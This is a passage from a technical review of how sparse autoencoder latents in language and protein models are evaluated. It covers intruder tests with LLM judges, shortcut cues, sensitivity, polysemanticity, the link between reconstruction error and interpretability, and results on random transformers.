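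The judge found the intruder 86 percent of the time for an autoencoder with 32 active latents per passage, and 76 percent for one with 128. These figures are high partly because only the strongest activations count and because nine examples make a pattern easier to see than four do.

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied Paulo and Belrose's version of the test to a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Each example was a stretch of 33 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, with the active positions highlighted. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also saw each protein's name and some notes from a protein database.

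Before testing any latents, they tried the judge on 20 controls with known answers, one for each amino acid. The judge got only 17 percent right, slightly below chance, because its answers were limited to 16 tokens. When they raised the limit to 512 tokens, accuracy rose to 97 percent, while changes to the wording of the prompt made much less difference. Without the controls, they might have concluded that the autoencoder had no interpretable latents.

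The next test covered 141 latents that are active fairly rarely. The judge's average accuracy was 34 percent, and 17 latents reached the pass mark of 50 percent. But 61 latents scored significantly better than chance, so counting all of those as interpretable would have more than tripled the total. The judge was right 28 percent of the time when the intruder came first and 40 percent when it came last. Since the order was random, this adds noise but doesn't favor any latent.

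Jedryszek and Crook kept the description of a latent separate from the test, for the same reason as Paulo and Belrose. A language model described each latent in one sentence, the judge never saw the description, and the researchers checked it against databases afterwards. For the 17 latents that passed, every claim about which amino acid was involved held up. Claims about the context, such as that the amino acids bind zinc, held up in only 11 of the 16 cases that they could test. The reverse happened too, when a latent with a score of 42 percent failed the test but had a description that the database supported. A single combined score would have hidden both kinds of case. (The judge relied mostly on which amino acids were highlighted, so passing says little about context.)

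The whole test cost $28.76, or about 20 cents per latent, whereas Hoyle and colleagues paid human judges about $7 per topic in 2021. But dictionaries are much larger than topic models. Testing all 16 million latents that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 would cost more than $3 million at 20 cents each, so researchers would have to test a sample of a large dictionary or use something like the embedding method.

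Explanation-based scores also remain in use. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) examines how much an autoencoder's latents change when researchers retrain it from a different random start. It rates latents by detection, and its analysis of what the explanations say includes only latents with a detection accuracy above 0.7. An explanation-based score makes sense here because the analysis needs the explanations to be accurate, which an intruder test would not check.

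## What a high intruder score does not show

A judge who finds the intruder has noticed some difference between it and the other examples, but the score doesn't record which one. It may have been the meaning of the texts, a repeated word, or where the researchers placed the highlighting. The other examples are also all inputs that activate the latent, so even a judge who understands them perfectly doesn't see inputs that fit the same pattern but don't activate it.

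### Simple rules that match the judge

Jedryszek and Crook checked what their judge, Claude, was relying on. A latent in their protein-structure model can depend on the kind of amino acid, on its surroundings, or on both. They wrote three rules that use only the highlighted amino acids and applied them to the same 5,640 items Claude had answered.

| Method | Share of intruders found |
|---|---|
| Compare the mix of highlighted amino acids | 0.363 |
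| Compare the mix of nine chemical classes | 0.351 |
| Look for the example without the most common amino acid | 0.326 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.343 |
| Random guessing | 0.200 |

The best rule did slightly better than Claude, by more than chance would explain, and passed 16 of the 17 latents that Claude had passed. Claude also had the neighboring amino acids, the protein's name and notes from a database, but this extra information apparently made almost no difference to which latents passed.

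In 150 items, the most common highlighted amino acid happened to be the same in the intruder as in the genuine examples. Claude found only 15 percent of these intruders, compared with 35 percent in the other items for the same latents, so it relied on the kind of amino acid. This doesn't show that Claude can't read context, because its instructions were to consider the kind of amino acid first, and many of these latents may have no consistent context to find.

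A latent for one amino acid is interpretable, so it should pass the test, but passing shows nothing more. One of the 17 latents is active on 98 percent of tryptophans in the data. Another is active on only 0.3 percent of histidines, and about half of those are in a short sequence from the active site of enzymes called kinases. Biologists would find the second latent much more interesting. Autoencoders find hundreds of latents for single amino acids even in a protein model with shuffled weights. But the judge never sees a histidine on which the second latent is inactive, so the judge can't tell whether it represents histidine in general or this one site.

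Language model latents that respond to a single token cause the same problem. If four texts have "stop" highlighted and the fifth has "dog", a program that only compares strings will find the intruder. Such latents may be common. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini classify the latents of crosscoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but read several layers of a model at once. Of the 16,384 latents in a standard crosscoder on the language model Gemma 2 2B, it classified 6,624 as surface patterns, such as digits or closing brackets, and only 405 as having a shared meaning, such as US states.

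The proportion may differ for ordinary sparse autoencoders, and the researchers warn that GPT-4o mini does not always make this distinction reliably. Still, a digit detector would probably get a nearly perfect intruder score, so a dictionary could reach a high average mostly through latents of this kind.

### Cues in the highlighting

A judge might be able to pick out the intruder without reading the highlighted items. In the protein test, every genuine example is centered on the position where the latent is most active, so its middle amino acid is always highlighted. If the researchers had highlighted random positions in the intruder, its middle would usually have been unmarked, and checking only for an unmarked middle would have found 80 percent of the intruders.

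Jedryszek and Crook removed this cue by borrowing the highlighting from the latent itself:

1. Take a stretch of protein centered on the peak of a different latent, and discard its highlighting.
2. Choose one of the tested latent's own activating examples that does not appear in this item.
3. Copy that example's highlighting onto the intruder, position by position.

If the borrowed pattern marks positions 17 and 20, the intruder gets marks at the same positions, whatever amino acids are there. A rule that uses only the positions now finds 20.4 percent of the intruders, which is almost exactly chance.

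The number of marks can still be a small cue to the intruder, because the borrowed pattern can come from a different activation level. Claude was right in 48 percent of the items where the intruder's number of marks stood out and in 32 percent of the rest. The researchers estimate that this cue added about three percentage points to Claude's overall accuracy.

In Paulo and Belrose's language version of the test, the intruder has a matching number of highlighted tokens, but they are placed at random. If a latent is always active on three adjacent tokens, scattered highlighting could reveal the intruder, because three random tokens out of 32 are adjacent less than 1 percent of the time. Random highlighting also often lands on words like "of", which may look wrong next to four texts with highlighted nouns. It's unclear how much these cues raised the published scores. Copying the highlight positions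 from another text would remove the position cue, but the highlights would still land on the wrong kinds of words.

### Matched intruders

An intrusion test can show whether context matters only if the intruder superficially resembles the genuine examples. Jedryszek and Crook recommend intruders with the same highlighted amino acid for this purpose. The equivalent for a latent that is active on "stop" would be a text in which "stop" is highlighted but the latent is inactive.

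The result would depend on what the latent represents:

- If the latent is active on every "stop", no matched intruder exists, and the simple description is correct.
- If it is active only in phrases like "don't stop", the intruder might be a text about a bus stop. A judge who reads the context can find it.
- If it is active on some occurrences of "stop" and not on others for no apparent reason, matched intruders are easy to collect, but judges will do no better than chance.

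An ordinary intruder test could give all three latents a perfect score. The 150 matched items in the protein experiment can't replace a test designed this way, because they arose by accident and there are fewer than two per latent. A precaution that takes less work is to run a surface rule on the ordinary items and report how many latents pass only with the real judge. In the protein experiment, that number would have been one of 17.

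A matched test also needs a judge that can read context, and the usual controls may not establish this. The 20 controls that Jedryszek and Crook used to find the right answer limit for Claude are an example. (The limit was not the only cause of the first, near-chance result. The program that read the answers also expected a bare number, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 86 percent even with the short limit because it tended to reply with just the number.)

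All 20 controls represented single amino acids, so Claude's final accuracy of 97 percent shows only that it could recognize amino acids. The researchers also tried their best latents for six structural or functional concepts, and Claude's accuracy averaged 48 percent. Only the three latents that were active mostly on one amino acid reached 50 percent. A better control would be a latent whose context is known, tested with matched intruders.

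Explanation-based scores also depend on how the test is set up. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored about 250 latents from each of two language models, varying the text collection, the random sample of examples, the explainer and the wording. Together, these choices caused more variation in the scores than the type of autoencoder did. When the researchers drew a new sample of examples, the ten latents with the best detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance.

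The intruder test averages over many samples for each latent, but picking out the latents with the highest scores still favors those that scored well by chance. If a latent's true accuracy is 60 percent, it has about a one in six chance of scoring at least 80 percent on ten items. With 50 items, the chance is below 1 in 200. Anyone who selects latents by a high score should therefore test them again on new items.

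### Similarity depends on the context

A more basic difficulty is that the right answer can depend on which category the judge is meant to use. In "apple, orange, android", an example from Klindt and colleagues, the intruder is "android" if the category is fruits and "orange" if it is operating systems.

The researchers use the example to explain why a fixed measure of similarity can't replace the judge. Suppose that people's sense of how different two inputs are were a fixed number, *d*_h. The latent *f* has its own measure of difference, the gap between its two activations. One could then call a latent interpretable if the two measures agree, and look for the latent with the smallest total mismatch:

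$$f^*=\arg\min_f\sum_{i,j}\big|d_h(x_i,x_j)-d_f(x_i,x_j)\big|,\qquad d_f(x_i,x_j)=|f(x_i)-f(x_j)|$$

Now take a fruit latent that is 1 for "apple" and "orange" and 0 for "android", and an operating-system latent that is 1 for "apple" and "android" and 0 for "orange". With some invented values for *d*_h:

| Pair | Difference for a person | Difference for the fruit latent | Difference for the operating-system latent |
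|---|---|---|---|
| apple, orange | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| apple, android | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| orange, android | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Total mismatch | | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The operating-system latent looks much worse, although both are equally clear. The invented values simply assume that the person is thinking of fruit. Someone thinking of phones would give "apple" and "android" a small difference, and the ranking would reverse. Klindt and colleagues conclude that scores based on pairwise similarity are insufficient, and they call for measures that take the context into account. The same objection applies to the distance ratio for word vectors and, to some extent, to example embedding scoring. (Fine-tuning on highlighted texts probably helped the embedding method because the highlighting provides some of the context.)

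In an intruder test, the judge can infer the context from the other examples, but a few examples can suggest the wrong context. Suppose half of all texts are in the past tense, regardless of the latent. With four genuine texts and an intruder, there is a one in four chance that a genuine text is the only one that differs in tense. With nine genuine texts and an intruder, the chance is less than 2 percent. A judge who notices tense will therefore be misled much less often if the test shows more examples.

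A correct answer also doesn't show which category the judge had in mind. If the genuine items are "apple, orange, pear, plum" and the intruder is "chair", the judge may be thinking of fruit, food, or things that grow on trees. All three lead to the same answer, so the score can't distinguish between them. "Carrot" would be a better intruder for ruling out food. This is another reason to choose intruders that are similar to the genuine items instead of random ones.

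### Inputs that the latent misses

Suppose a collection of texts contains 1,000 harmful requests, and a latent is active on 100 of them and on nothing else. All of its activating examples are harmful requests, so it can get a perfect intruder score. But its sensitivity is only 10 percent, and someone who used it to find harmful requests would miss the other 900.

The kinase latent in the protein experiment is a real example. It passed the intruder test, but it was active on only nine of the 23 places in the data where the sequence occurs. (The researchers counted a latent as active only above 60 percent of its maximum, so it may have responded weakly to some of the others.)

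Klindt and colleagues write that word intrusion tests specificity, roughly whether a component is active only on inputs that fit its meaning. They suggest that topic intrusion, in which a judge looks for the topic that doesn't belong to a document, might be a good way to test sensitivity. Topic intrusion starts from an input and tests whether the right components are active. If a model has failed to assign a fitting topic to a document, that topic may be used as the intruder, and the judge will have trouble identifying it as one.

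In a version for latents, the judge would read a text and see several latents, each represented by a few activating examples. All but one, the intruder, would be active on the text. Choosing the intruder at random from the inactive latents, as in 2009, would make the test almost useless for measuring sensitivity. If ten latents in a dictionary of 16,000 should be active on a text but are not, a random intruder would be one of those ten in only about one of every 1,600 items. The test would have to draw its intruders from inactive latents whose examples resemble the text.

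As of December 2026, there seems to be no published topic-intrusion test on sparse autoencoder latents. The closest experiment is probably in *Model Directions, Not Words*, where people and language models compare how well two topic models describe a document. Some of the topic models build their topics from latents, but each topic combines many latents, and a language model has filtered out those that seemed spurious or irrelevant before the judging. A good result is therefore weak evidence that any single latent is active where it should be.

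### Measuring sensitivity with new texts

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity directly. Their method needs neither an explanation nor a judge:

1. Search two million tokens of text for places where the latent is active, and collect 15 short examples. Ten of them are the strongest activations, and the other five are a sample that favors strong ones.
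2. Show the examples to GPT-4.1 mini and have it write ten new texts of the same kind.
3. Run the original model on the new texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share on which it is active.

If a latent's examples all mention watermelons, the new texts should too, and a sensitive latent should be active on all of them.

The main experiment used an autoencoder with about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B. The researchers sampled 10,000 latents and kept 2,061, excluding those that had too few examples or were often inactive when the surrounding text was cut short. Most of the remaining latents had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 latents with an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. The correlation between sensitivity and auto-interpretability scores was only 0.24.

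Low sensitivity could mean that GPT-4.1 mini had written unsuitable texts. To check this, the researchers showed people a latent's activating examples with one additional text, without saying where it came from. People rated 79 percent of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 percent of the 24 real activating texts. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated. The sample of real texts was so small that the true difference could be considerably larger than four points, but most of the failures were clearly not due to unsuitable texts.

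Tian and colleagues write that "many" interpretable latents have poor sensitivity. The 82 latents are about 6 percent of the interpretable ones, which is a small share, though 6 percent of a million latents would be about 60,000. The true share may well be higher, because the filtering removed rare latents and those that depend on long contexts. Tian and colleagues measured interpretability with an explanation-based score, so it's unknown how many latents with a high *intruder* score have low sensitivity.

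Their method also misses any gap already present in the activating examples, because the new texts resemble those examples. If a latent for harmful requests is active only on requests about weapons, GPT-4.1 mini will write more requests about weapons, and the latent will seem perfectly sensitive.

Average sensitivity was lower for larger dictionaries, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. If a dictionary has one latent for mathematics and another for algebra, the algebra latent's direction can come to include the direction for mathematics. The autoencoder then needs only one active latent for a text about algebra instead of two, so training for sparsity encourages absorption. The mathematics latent is inactive on algebra, but an intruder test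 never shows this because the latent's activating examples are all about other mathematics.

### Latents that disappear when the wording changes

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases instead of newly written examples. They reworded a text that activated a latent and checked whether the latent was still active. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, varying the dictionary size and the number of active latents, *k*.

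Common latents mostly still activated on the reworded text. For rare latents, defined here as those active 0.5 to 5 percent of the time, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 with *k* = 32 to 0.591 with *k* = 64 and 0.497 with *k* = 128. Dictionary size made little difference.

The researchers trace this to the cutoff in a TopK autoencoder. A latent just above the cutoff can drop out because another latent now scores slightly higher. With a larger *k*, the scores around the cutoff were closer together. After rewording, the active latents nearest the cutoff dropped out 94 percent of the time, and those farthest above it less than 1 percent of the time. When the researchers added a training term that keeps active latents ranked above competing ones in the paraphrase, the sensitivity of rare latents rose by 8.8 percentage points.

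*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines a related failure, in which adding compatible adjectives to a noun deactivates latents that were active on it. Some of this is unavoidable in a TopK autoencoder that already has *k* active latents, because a new latent for the adjective has to displace one of them.

A paraphrase can also change something that the latent correctly responds to. A latent for the word "begin" should be inactive if the paraphrase uses "start" instead, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some rare latents may represent such details. Their results conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that average sensitivity rose with the number of active latents, even after controlling for how often each latent is active. The experiments used different kinds of test texts and very different dictionary sizes, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict.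 It is therefore too early to recommend either a large or a small *k* to improve sensitivity.

### Two meanings in one latent

Zhang and Wang describe a hypothetical latent that is active on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles, together about 0.01 percent of tokens. An explainer might notice only Socrates. Randomly chosen texts will probably mention neither, so a scorer tested on them will correctly predict "inactive" every time, and the incomplete explanation will get a perfect score.

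An intruder test avoids this particular problem because four of the five texts always activate the latent, but it doesn't penalize the second meaning much. Suppose a judge sorts the texts by meaning without error, looks for texts that have no partner, and guesses if there are several. If both meanings are equally common, there are three possible cases:

- All four genuine texts have the same meaning (probability 1/8), and the judge finds the intruder.
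- Two are about Socrates and two about Los Angeles (3/8). The intruder is the only text without a partner, so the judge finds it again.
- Three have one meaning and one has the other (1/2). Two texts have no partner, and the judge is right half the time.

A latent with two equally common, unrelated meanings would have an expected accuracy of 75 percent, which is higher than people's average on real latents. If one of the two meanings accounted for 90 percent of the activating texts, the expected accuracy would be 85 percent. With three equally common, unrelated meanings, it would be 56 percent, still above the 50 percent mark in the protein experiment.

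The score can be even higher if one meaning activates the latent more strongly than the other. Paulo and Belrose take all four genuine texts from the same activation level. If Socrates activates the latent strongly and Los Angeles weakly, the genuine texts in each item will all share one meaning, and a perfect judge will always find the intruder. Their other version of the test, which uses an intruder from a different activation level of the same latent, could detect this.

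Topic models have the same problem when a single topic mixes music and taxes. But a topic has one fixed list of top words, so everyone sees the same mixture, while a latent's examples change from item to item. Researchers could adapt the word mixing task of Prouteau and colleagues by showing a judge eight activating texts and asking whether they come from one latent or two. If a latent had two equally common meanings, both would appear among the eight texts more than 99 percent of the time. If one meaning accounted for only 10 percent of the latent's examples, both would appear 57 percent of the time, so the judge would need several sets.

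### Hidden polysemanticity and redundancy

The average score of a dictionary can also hide where the unclear latents are. Most evaluations give every latent equal weight, but some latents are much more active than others. Zhang and Wang therefore compute each latent's dominance, its average share of the total activation:

$$\bar\rho_i=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}\right]$$

They then divide the latents into four equal groups by dominance and score them with a ranking test. A language model reads an explanation of the latent and three texts with low, medium and high activation, then ranks the texts by activation. A random order is right one time in six.

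Across more than 600 autoencoders, the model ranked the texts correctly 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 percent for the others. The difference was larger for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, at 5.9 percentage points, and was not significant for JumpReLU.

A latent can get a lower ranking score because its explanation is poor or its activation strength is hard to predict, so the score is not direct evidence that the latent has several meanings. To address some of these doubts, the researchers compared latents that were active equally often, and also changed the explainer and the judge. The difference remained. They also trained 210 autoencoders on artificial data with known concepts, which required no language model as a judge. The dominant latents were again less likely to be active within a single concept. The effect is probably real, but it doesn't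 mean that most dominant latents are unclear.

Dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median autoencoder, latents in the dominant quarter averaged 1.64 times as many redundant partners as active latents overall.

Two redundant latents can each look coherent. In one autoencoder, a latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "my" and "whose". The first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active on the same token only seven times. Yet their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations changed its predictions in nearly the same way. The researchers call this feature sharding, because the autoencoder seems to have split one direction among several latents that are active in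 different contexts.

A topic model can similarly split one theme into two topics that both pass an intrusion test. Topic diversity can reveal the split if the two topics share top words. For sharded latents, comparing the activating examples may not help, because they can be completely different. Comparing their decoder directions works better, though similar directions alone don't prove sharding. The researchers examined pairs of latents with similar directions. In about 22 percent of the pairs, the two latents were active in largely separate places, as with "the" and "my". In another 15 percent, one latent was active mostly where the other was active too.

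## Whether better reconstruction makes dictionaries more interpretable

Researchers usually compare sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents. Topic-model researchers similarly relied on held-out likelihood until Chang and colleagues found in 2009 that models with better likelihood often had less coherent topics. Reconstruction error may have the same weakness, but it is a squared distance rather than a probability, so the two measures may not be comparable.

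### Reconstruction error as a likelihood

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata derive one from the other. They start with a variant of latent Dirichlet allocation that generates vectors instead of words, which they call a continuous topic model. A single vector, the document's embedding, stands for each document. The model pictures this vector as the result of a random process:

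1. Draw the document's topic proportions θ from a Dirichlet distribution.
2. Draw the number of contributions from a Poisson distribution. (Contributions take the place of words.)
3. For each contribution, draw a topic according to θ, then a direction close to that topic's own direction, then a positive strength from a gamma distribution.
4. Multiply each direction by its strength, add up the results, and add Gaussian noise.

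To get from this process to a sparse autoencoder, they make three assumptions:

- The contributions are extremely numerous and extremely weak, but their expected total strength stays finite.
- All contributions from a topic point in exactly the same direction.
- Given the document's proportions, the total strength of one topic is independent of the total strength of any other.

Let *a*_k be the total strength of topic *k*, and let *W* be the matrix whose columns are the topic directions. The embedding **D** is then *W***a** plus noise. An autoencoder's decoder also computes *W***a**, apart from an offset.

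The most probable strengths for a given embedding maximize the posterior probability, which is proportional to the prior probability of the strengths times the probability of the embedding given those strengths. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum. If the noise has variance σ², the term for the embedding becomes a squared error. The sum of all strengths, *s*, has a gamma distribution with shape κ and rate β, which adds β*s* + (1 − κ) log *s*. The Dirichlet distribution adds a term for the proportions.

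Girrbach and Akata then set κ to 1 and choose a Dirichlet distribution that makes all proportions equally probable. Both logarithmic terms disappear, and what remains, up to a constant, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{a})=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert\mathbf{D}-W\mathbf{a}\rVert_2^2+\beta\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert_1,\qquad a_k\ge 0$$

The strengths can't be negative, so their sum equals their L1 norm. Multiplying by 2σ² gives the loss of an autoencoder with an L1 penalty of λ = 2σ²β. The reconstruction error therefore corresponds to the likelihood, and the penalty corresponds to the prior. For example, if σ² is 0.5, lowering the squared error by 1 raises the log probability of the embedding by 1.

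One step of the derivation is questionable. The strengths match the document's topic proportions closely only if κ is large, but the L1 penalty requires κ to be 1. This mainly weakens the case for reading a latent's activation as a topic proportion. The loss doesn't depend on this step, because a standard argument from sparse coding gives the same loss by assuming that each activation has its own exponential distribution.

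For TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty, Girrbach and Akata drop the assumption of countless weak contributions. Most topics then have a strength of exactly zero, and finding the most probable strengths would require trying every possible set of active topics. Their largest text autoencoder has 49,152 latents with 32 active at a time, so there are more than 10¹¹⁴ possible sets. The encoder instead picks one set directly, and training minimizes only the reconstruction error.

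In 2009, Chang and colleagues scored each test document's words with topic proportions estimated from those same words. Reconstruction error similarly measures how well an autoencoder's activations reproduce the vector they were computed from. Both measures favor models that can adapt closely to a single input.

### Document embeddings are not token activations

The derivation applies to any vector, but all of Girrbach and Akata's experiments use embeddings of whole documents or images. In latent Dirichlet allocation, the words of a document share one set of topic proportions. An autoencoder for a language model gets a separate vector for every token, so the derivation treats each token as its own document and doesn't connect tokens from the same text.

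An embedding model is meant to summarize a text, so much of the information in its vectors is probably about themes, though Girrbach and Akata note that the vectors also contain information such as sentiment and document length. Token activations have to support next-token prediction, which also requires information about grammar and position. Their features probably aren't independent, because a token about algebra is usually also about mathematics. Blei and Lafferty objected to a similar assumption of independence in latent Dirichlet allocation when they introduced the correlated topic model.

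The derivation makes reconstruction error a reasonable counterpart of likelihood for transformer activations, but it can't show that latents trained on those activations behave like topics.

### An intruder test on topics built from latents

Girrbach and Akata also compared their method with other topic models. They trained an autoencoder with 3,072 latents on the document embeddings of each of five text collections, and learned a distribution over words for each latent. They then grouped latents with similar words into 50 to 500 topics.

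In the intruder test, the language model Phi-4 was given five words drawn from a topic's 20 most probable, plus one word from another topic, and had to identify the intruder. Random guessing would be correct about 17 percent of the time. Phi-4 also rated the coherence of each topic from 0 to 100.

| Number of topics | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders found, autoencoder topics (%) | 54.3 | 51.5 | 46.6 | 43.5 | 40.5 |
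| Intruders found, best other model (%) | 44.6 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 33.4 | 31.8 |
| Coherence rating, autoencoder topics | 77.3 | 78.0 | 75.7 | 74.2 | 71.2 |

These results help separate the effects of likelihood and the number of topics, which rose together in 2009. All five columns here come from the same trained autoencoders, so the reconstruction error is identical across them, but accuracy still fell by 14 percentage points. More topics can therefore make intruders harder to find even when the model's fit doesn't change, perhaps because the intruder more often comes from a closely related topic.

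The lead over the other models is less certain. Phi-4 found only about 21 percent of intruders in 50 topics from Dirichlet-VAE and 22 percent for the Embedded Topic Model, but people found most of the intruders when Hoyle and colleagues tested both models. The two tests used different collections and judges, and drawing from 20 words makes the test harder. Hoyle and colleagues had also tuned each model's settings, so some of the models in the newer comparison may have had poor settings.

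The test also provides little evidence about single latents, because each topic merges many of them. The grouping step favors latents with similar words, which probably raises coherence.

Girrbach and Akata conclude that latents are themes that jointly explain an embedding, not single-meaning controls for steering a model. Disappointing steering results fit this view, but the derivation doesn't imply it. If an embedding is a sum of topic directions, adding more of one direction should give the embedding of a document with more of that topic. Experiments are needed to determine whether a language model responds the same way.

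The evidence for themes is mixed. Given a document and a topic that was active on it, Phi-4 rated the topic relevant only 38 percent of the time. The best other model reached 29 percent.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The 2009 experiments led to a weak claim, that likelihood doesn't guarantee coherence, and a strong one, that improving likelihood harms coherence. For sparse autoencoders there is also a third:

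- Better reconstruction doesn't predict more interpretable latents.
- Better reconstruction comes at the expense of interpretability.
- Interpretable latents aren't necessarily the features that the language model itself uses.

The last claim could be true even if the other two were false. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, similarly distinguishes whether a description of a latent predicts its activations, whether it identifies a computation the model performs, and whether the latent is useful for some task. Success at one of these doesn't imply success at the others.

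Most of the evidence on all three claims comes from explanation-based scores. Apparently nobody has trained many autoencoders on a language model and compared their reconstruction errors with their intruder scores, which would be the closest equivalent to the 2009 experiment.

### Where reconstruction is a poor guide

An early comparison with human judges used image models without autoencoders. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested the units of nine networks with a two-choice task. A person sees images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then decides which of two new images activates it strongly. Unlike an intruder test, the task shows judges what the unit does not respond to.

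Models that were larger or trained on more data did not have more interpretable units. The newest models seemed less interpretable than older ones, and Zimmermann and colleagues suggest a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy in modern models. The evidence for a trade-off is weak because the comparison covers only nine networks, which differ in many ways. It is stronger evidence that improving a model's main performance measure doesn't by itself make its units more interpretable. Image recognition accuracy is also quite different from reconstruction error, so the result applies to autoencoders only by analogy.

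In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) scored more than 200 autoencoders of seven types on eight measures, including an explanation-based interpretability score and practical tasks such as making a model forget something. Improvements in reconstruction and sparsity, the usual measures, did not reliably lead to better practical performance.

A Matryoshka autoencoder contains a series of nested dictionaries. Each smaller dictionary has to reconstruct the activations without the latents outside it, which makes it harder for specialized latents to replace general ones on inputs where both apply. Matryoshka autoencoders did slightly worse on the usual measures, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction error would have rejected them, but they were much better at separating concepts.

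Some of the mismatch may come from noise in the benchmark. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same autoencoder repeatedly with different random seeds, compared scores with the truth on artificial data, and checked whether the scores could distinguish earlier from later stages of training. Two of the benchmark's measures failed more than one check, and the others were noisier than researchers had assumed. Noise weakens any correlation, so reconstruction could be a somewhat better guide to interpretability than the benchmark results suggest.

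### Paying for interpretability with reconstruction

The easiest way to improve reconstruction is to let more latents be active at once, but this probably makes latents harder to interpret. In the search-engine experiment by Park and colleagues, a language model found fewer intruders when more latents were active per passage, though that comparison covers only two autoencoders and their strongest activations.

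A team at Google DeepMind compared several types of autoencoder with different numbers of active latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, used an explanation-based score and averaged it in two ways. The ordinary average gives every latent equal weight. The other gives more weight to latents that are active more often:

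$$\text{weighted score}=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,q_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Here *p*_i is the share of tokens on which latent *i* is active, and *q*_i is its interpretability score. Suppose a dictionary has 990 latents that score 0.9 and are each active on 0.1 percent of tokens, and ten that score 0.1 and are each active on 20 percent. The ordinary average is 0.89, but the weighted score is 0.36. Someone who looks at the active latents on a random token will mostly see the low-scoring ones.

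The ordinary averages showed no clear pattern. The weighted scores fell for nearly all types of autoencoder as more latents became active, as one would expect from a trade-off. The exception was a variant with a modified penalty on the number of active latents. Smith and colleagues had noticed that the usual penalty depends only on the latents' average frequency, so one latent that is active on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 50 latents that are each active on 1 percent. They added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency, which largely eliminated latents active on more than about 10 percent of tokens.

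The new term made reconstruction slightly worse and tended to improve the weighted interpretability score. Beyond a certain point, the variant's latents even became more interpretable as the number active per token increased. The researchers could not explain this. They also warn that the term may just split an unclear latent into several rarer, equally unclear ones.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, made a more drastic change by setting every active latent to exactly 1. They did so to remove the difference between strong activations and weak ones, which are often harder to interpret. They mainly used skip transcoders on SmolLM2 135M. The binary versions did as well as the ordinary ones or better on fuzzing, but they reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. Putting their output into the language model also harmed its predictions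 more.

When the latents are weighted by frequency, the ordinary dictionaries scored slightly better on interpretability than the binary ones. One binary dictionary had latents that were active on more than half of all tokens and made no sense, while no latent in its ordinary counterpart was active on more than 10 percent. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information from the weak activations had moved into these very frequent latents. If so, the binary dictionary lost accuracy without becoming more interpretable overall, and its unweighted average rose mostly because the unclear activations had moved into those latents.

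Quirke and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a skip connection, a direct linear path from a transcoder's input to its output, improved reconstruction without lowering interpretability scores. This was probably because the latents no longer had to represent the part of the computation that a linear map could handle.

As with topic models, the effect of better reconstruction on interpretability depends on what one changes to achieve it. Letting more latents be active tends to improve reconstruction and hurt interpretability, but a better design can improve one without hurting the other, so the evidence doesn't support a general conflict between the two.

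### Interpretable latents from untrained transformers

If a high interpretability score showed that an autoencoder had found what a language model learned, then an autoencoder trained on a model that had learned nothing should get a low score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on five versions:

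- the ordinary trained model;
- the model at the start of training, before it had learned anything;
- the trained model with all of its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- the same, but with the original token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input);
- a control in which every occurrence of a token got a new random vector.

For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 latents, and the researchers scored the explanations by fuzzing. Trained and random models got similar scores in many settings, especially among the larger models, and only the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and random models.

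Judging by the control, the interpretability probably comes from each token having similar vectors wherever it occurs. A random transformer still turns the token "stop" into similar vectors each time, so an autoencoder can learn a latent for it. In the control, "stop" has a different vector at each occurrence, so the autoencoder has no consistent pattern to learn.

Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple calculation. If a vector is a sparse sum of directions, **x** = *D***z**, then multiplying it by random weights *W* gives *WD***z**, which changes the directions but not the sparse coefficients **z**. The argument isn't exact for transformers because they also contain nonlinear steps. In small experiments, random networks kept much of the sparse structure and sometimes seemed to increase it.

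A different measure did separate trained from random models. For each latent, the researchers computed how its activation is spread over distinct tokens:

$$H=-\sum_t r_t\log_2 r_t$$

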